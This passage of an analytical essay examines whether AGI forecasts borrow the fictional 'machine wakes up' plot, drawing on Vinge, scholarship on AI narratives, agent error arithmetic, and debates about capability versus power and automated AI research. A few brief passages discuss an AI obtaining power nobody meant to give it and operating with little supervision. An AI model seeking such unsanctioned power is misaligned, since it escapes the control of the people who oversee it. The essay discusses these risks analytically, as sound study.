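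Nine of the 30 numbered sources in Vinge's essay are novels or stories, including two of his own. He illustrates how fast the change might be with Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which it takes hours. He also imagines the event surprising researchers, because all their earlier models had been "catatonic".

Vinge, however, based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is nearly the same range.

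The workshop also shows how much such a date depends on one's view of the brain. Some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it, and others that they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap takes about 10 doublings, or 15 years, and the second about 33 doublings, or 50 years. Counting from 1992, those give 2007 and 2042. (Vinge thought that with the larger gap the event might never come, because hardware could stop improving first.)

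Fiction probably gave Vinge the image of waking, but he seems to have given a range of calendar years so that people could hold him to it. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making this kind of claim for thirty years. Without a fixed year such as 2030, a forecast of "thirty years from now" can move forward with the calendar forever.

The forecast range ends in four years. Vinge still thought it reasonable in notes from 2003, which appear in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). He also separated a "hard takeoff", in which the change takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which lasts decades or perhaps more than a century. A soft takeoff has no single moment of change, so by 2003 the best-known forecast of machines waking up allowed for the possibility that no such moment would occur.

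### What scholars have shown about influence

Several scholars study AI narratives, the stories people tell about intelligent machines. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
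| AI that fulfils one's desires | People becoming redundant to each other |
| Power over others | AI turning against people |

None of the eight themes is about when AI will arrive or how suddenly. Cave and Dihal also argue that such perceptions "can influence" how people develop, use and regulate AI. That is plausible, but sorting stories by theme doesn't measure their effect. The Royal Society's *AI narratives* project is just as careful, asking how portrayals "might shape" what the public thinks.

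There is better evidence about individual researchers. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that after Isaac Asimov's robot story "Runaround" appeared in 1942, he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes him, and adds that Minsky later co-wrote a thriller and that John McCarthy, another founder, wrote a short story about a robot and a baby. Minsky's account is direct testimony that fiction drew him into the field, but not that he got his ideas about when machines would think from fiction.

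Scientists have also influenced fiction. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, traces the idea of AI as a threat to human existence back to fiction, but also writes that AI scientists' own story seduced Stanley Kubrick when he made *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If scientists gave Kubrick the idea and HAL then inspired younger scientists, we can't tell from a likeness between a film and a forecast which came first. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) adopts the philosopher Stephen Cave's word for this relationship, "entangled".

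Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, has a simpler explanation for how films portray AI. Writers need a character, so they give machines intentions and feelings that real ones lack. Skynet and HAL serve the drama, and often stand for something else, such as an organisation that cannot admit its mistakes. The needs of drama probably also explain why the machine wakes at a single moment, since a computer waking at 2:14 a.m. is much easier to film than eight years of rising test scores. Hermann warns against treating such stories as foresight, but she raises their effect on AI research only as a hypothetical.

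Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, points to a much older story, the end of the world in early Jewish and Christian writings. In *Apocalyptic AI*, he compared these writings with popular science books on robotics and AI and found the same three elements in both: a sense of not belonging in the present world, a longing for a new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live in it (Geraci, 2008). His later book with the same main title goes further, saying that hopes of uploading human minds into machines "borrow from" those traditions (Geraci, 2010).

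Geraci's comparison fits the division into before and after very well, but it has less to do with one machine waking up, because in his account it is mainly people and their world that change. It also complicates any claim that AI forecasts inherited their turning point from films. If they did inherit it from a story, both they and science fiction could have got it from religion. In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) notes that science fiction authors, scientists and futurists have all predicted since the middle of the 20th century that human-level AI would arrive soon, so the three groups have had plenty of time to copy each other.

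### How the cases compare with the plot

This table scores the main cases against the five features. The flood insurance policy is a control, because insurers clearly did not base it on a story about a machine that wakes up.

| Case | One machine | One moment | Change in kind | Immediate recognition | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator 2* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | Yes | Yes, but undated | Yes | No | Not at first |
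| Vinge's 1993 essay | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Flood policy | – | Yes | No | Yes | For the payout |
| HLMI survey question | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Metaculus question on general AI | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Microsoft–OpenAI clause of 2019 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | For the contract |
| OpenAI's target of March 2028 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brockman's "AGI era" | Yes | Roughly | Partly | No | Yes |
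| AI Futures Project's milestones | Partly | No, five | No | No | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. The Microsoft–OpenAI contract scores "partly" because it defined AGI by economic work, which comes in degrees, but treated "pre-AGI" technology as a different sort of property from AGI. Metaculus scores "yes" for one machine because it requires a single unified system to pass all four tests, though that rule would make sense even without the story of a machine waking up.

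The two features that the cases share most often, a moment and a before and after, are weak evidence of borrowing from the story, because the flood policy has them too. Any dated threshold needs a moment, and any contract that depends on it has a before and an after. A change in kind and immediate recognition would be stronger evidence, since a forecast can do without either, but the AGI cases mostly lack them. For example, HLMI could arrive without anybody noticing, because the survey's threshold depends on what machines could do, not on what people use them for.

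Brockman's announcement comes closest to the story of a machine that wakes up. It has a named model, an approximate date and a new era, and he has called AGI a "spiritual concept". But he expects people to settle on the date later, which would make them more like Heinlein's repairman than Skynet's operators.

### Likeness and descent

Forecasters' use of a single date is poor evidence that they copied from fiction, because they have good reasons of their own to use one. Similarly, two students who both write that Paris is the capital of France haven't necessarily copied from each other, though a teacher would suspect copying if both wrote Lyon.

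Some dates come from extending a trend, as Vinge did with hardware and the AI Futures Project did with time horizons. Others come from scoring, since Metaculus can't rank its forecasters until a question resolves. In the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, the single moment came from drafting, because the contract had to specify when the licence would end. I. J. Good, a British mathematician whom Vinge quotes, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century. Much like a modern forecast, this gave a probability and a deadline. Good defined the machine by what it could do and did not require it to wake up.

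To show that forecasts borrowed the single date from the story of a machine that wakes up, a historian would look for a detail that the story needs and a forecast doesn't. A forecasting question about job automation that required the machine to be self-aware would be a good candidate. Goertzel's definition of AGI comes nearest, with its "reasonable degree of self-understanding", but he could have included that for an engineering reason, since a system that knows its own weaknesses may learn better. Gubrud, who used the term first, said that his machines need not be conscious.

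Documents would be even better evidence, such as an early draft of a survey question or contract that mentions a film, or an email in which the writer explains why they wanted a single date. The papers from Musk's lawsuit were a rare chance to look for such evidence, but the passages journalists quoted are about money, control and paid work.

Researchers could test whether stories affect people's answers by randomly assigning half of a group to read Heinlein's account of Mike waking and the other half to read a history of electrification. Everyone would give 10%, 50% and 90% dates for the same AGI threshold and say whether they thought the public would notice when it arrived. If the first group gave narrower ranges or was more likely to expect the public to notice, the story would have affected their answers. In Grace and colleagues' survey, asking for probabilities instead of years moved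 the typical answer by two decades, so such effects are large enough to look for. The experiment still wouldn't explain why Grace and colleagues asked for a date at all.

On present evidence, fiction seems to have given people a way to picture AGI's arrival more than it gave forecasters the practice of dating it. The story may influence people who read forecasts more than people who write them. A researcher can define HLMI without mentioning consciousness and still see a newspaper illustrate the result with the Terminator. Agüera y Arcas's remark to Musser that many people who talk about AGI are really asking whether the machine has a soul suggests the same.

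### How a pass-or-fail test creates a jump

Steady progress can look like an awakening for a reason that has nothing to do with stories. Suppose a task has 50 steps, an AI agent must get every one right, and its mistakes are independent of each other. If it succeeds at each step with probability r, it completes the task with probability

r⁵⁰.

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of completing a 50-step task without an error, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance. The table shows a hypothetical agent whose error rate per step halves every six months.

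| Months from now | Errors per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Average steps before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 6 | 5% | 7.7% | 19 |
| 12 | 2.5% | 28% | 39 |
| 18 | 1.25% | 53% | 79 |
| 24 | 0.625% | 73% | 159 |

(The last column assumes that the agent can continue past 50 steps.) Somebody who tried the task today and again in 18 months would see a useless agent become one that usually succeeds. But the number of steps before the agent's first mistake would roughly double every six months throughout that period, with nothing special about the month in which the agent passed 50%.

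Researchers argued about this effect in 2023. The year before, some had reported "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones appeared to gain abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. In arithmetic, for instance, a model got no credit unless every digit was correct. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

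Jason Wei, who had co-written the original claim, answered that partial credit can be the wrong measure, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks performance stayed at the level of guessing until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with smooth scoring. So the scoring explains many of the apparent jumps, but probably not all. The models in that argument are now several generations old, but the arithmetic of the 50 steps doesn't depend on them.

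Wei's point also applies to work. A company that needs all 50 steps done has no use for the agent today but may want it badly in 18 months, so that company does see a jump. Companies with shorter or longer tasks would see it at other times. An agent becomes more likely than not to finish a 10-step task when its per-step error rate falls below about 6.7%. The threshold is 1.4% for 50 steps and 0.28% for 250. At the invented agent's pace, each of these roughly fivefold improvements takes around 14 months. The economy as a whole would see a long series of small jumps, and anyone setting an AGI date would have to pick one of them.

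A single new skill could still produce a sharp change across many tasks at once. Cotra and Narayanan discussed this possibility in April 2025. Cotra thinks AI's unreliability may come from one or two abilities that remain below human level, such as noticing and correcting its own mistakes. If the agent that errs on 10% of steps learned to catch and repair nine mistakes out of ten, its effective error rate would drop to 1%, and its chance of finishing the 50-step task would rise from 0.5% to 60% without any improvement in how it does the steps. If developers found a way to teach this skill all at once, tasks of many lengths would become feasible at the same time. Narayanan thought closing the gap between capability and reliability would most likely take a long time, though he agreed it didn't have to.

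### The argument that no threshold has sudden effects

A month later, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan made the general case against treating AGI as a single moment. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. The bomb was a proper milestone because nobody could doubt whether it had worked and it changed the world at once. They argue that AGI will have neither property.

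They doubt that anyone could observe AGI's arrival, because each way of defining it has a problem. Definitions by economic impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the state of the world more than the AI. For example, whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Society shouldn't and won't, so the AI can't do the whole job however capable it is. Definitions by what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, are very hard to test. Definitions by benchmark scores are easy to test, but developers can train models to do well on a benchmark without making them very useful elsewhere.

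One of their examples shows how ambiguous "capable" can be. Language models on their own are mediocre at chess, but one with internet access could download a chess program and beat any human. Whether the model is superhuman at chess therefore depends on what its owners let it connect to.

They doubt that the effects will be sudden because a technology has to spread through the economy, a process called diffusion. Companies have to turn a model into products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to settle the rules. This took decades with electricity and computers. Growth averaged less than 3% a year even in the Industrial Revolution, which was revolutionary because that growth continued. At 3%, an economy takes 23 years to double.

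Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar distinction about danger, between capability (what a system can do) and power (what people allow it to do). An AI could become much more capable without gaining any power if people kept control of its access to money, machines and other systems. They expect businesses to have good commercial reasons to keep that control, backed up by regulation. This part of the argument relies heavily on people choosing well in every company and country that has the technology. It also assumes that a very capable AI could not obtain power that nobody meant to give it, which many people who worry about AI would dispute.

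They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event" and has no implications for businesses. At the time, this was wrong for at least OpenAI and Microsoft, because a declaration by OpenAI's board could have ended some of Microsoft's rights. The conclusion has held up better since April 2026, when the two companies removed that provision. Brockman's and Huang's statements in September triggered no payments, and the stock market did not react to Huang's. Altman's suggestion that AGI had passed almost unnoticed also fits the conclusion, though his suggestion is hard to disprove.

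### Whether automated research could produce a real moment

The main reply is that AI research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. If AI can do that research, each system can help build a better one, and the change could be well advanced before most companies have finished reorganising. Cotra told Narayanan that she worries about "back-loaded" effects. AI companies might use their best systems mostly to improve AI, and outsiders would see little until the results reached them all at once.

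She also pointed out that she and Narayanan were asking about different events. He meant the point when AI will have changed every job, which depends on the slowest and most heavily regulated employers, while she meant the first explosive consequence, wherever it appears, perhaps through a harmful use that no regulator approved. Both could be right even if their dates were decades apart.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect bottlenecks to slow research as well, including the cost of computing, the need for data from the real world, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. A standard formula from computing shows how much bottlenecks matter. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by a factor of

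1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s].

If AI speeds up 80% of research tenfold, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the overall speedup would be limited to 5 times, because the other 20% would take as long as before. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan. But the limit rises steeply as the last bottlenecks disappear, reaching 20 times when AI can speed up 95% of the work and 100 times at 99%. Progress from 80% to 95% might take years of ordinary improvement, and the last few percentage points could then matter more than all the earlier ones. If there is a real moment of transition, it is probably near full automation.

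Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they could be wrong about self-improvement and that it might bring "some discontinuities in impact", and they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement, since AGI might arrive long before or long after AI can improve itself.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress is the best sign so far of a feedback loop. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from the report. Under the formula, AI that made half of the research six times faster would produce a speed-up of that size. The other half would remain a bottleneck, so the speed-up doesn't show that a runaway has begun.

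Narayanan told Cotra that he would change his mind if outsiders could see inside AI companies and found AI systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money with little supervision. He would take that as very strong evidence that the effects could arrive suddenly. METR's access to Anthropic is a step towards the openness both wanted. So far it has revealed only faster research, which falls well short of what Narayanan described.

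Mathematics has come closest of any field to an abrupt change. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2050, and it did so in 2026. This partly supports Cotra, because the result came with so little warning. It also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that useful AI will reach different fields at very different times. Mathematics has advantages that most work lacks, since a computer can check a proof, a wrong attempt harms nobody, and nobody has to retrain staff or write new regulations before a theorem counts.

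Even if automated research produced a real turning point, it would probably lack the fourth feature of the awakening plot. It would happen inside a company, spread over many systems and months of experiments, and the people watching would have noisy measurements that they might not be free to publish, as METR found at Anthropic. Historians might one day agree on the month of the turning point, but only in retrospect, much as Heinlein's repairman could say only that Mike had been awake for about a year.
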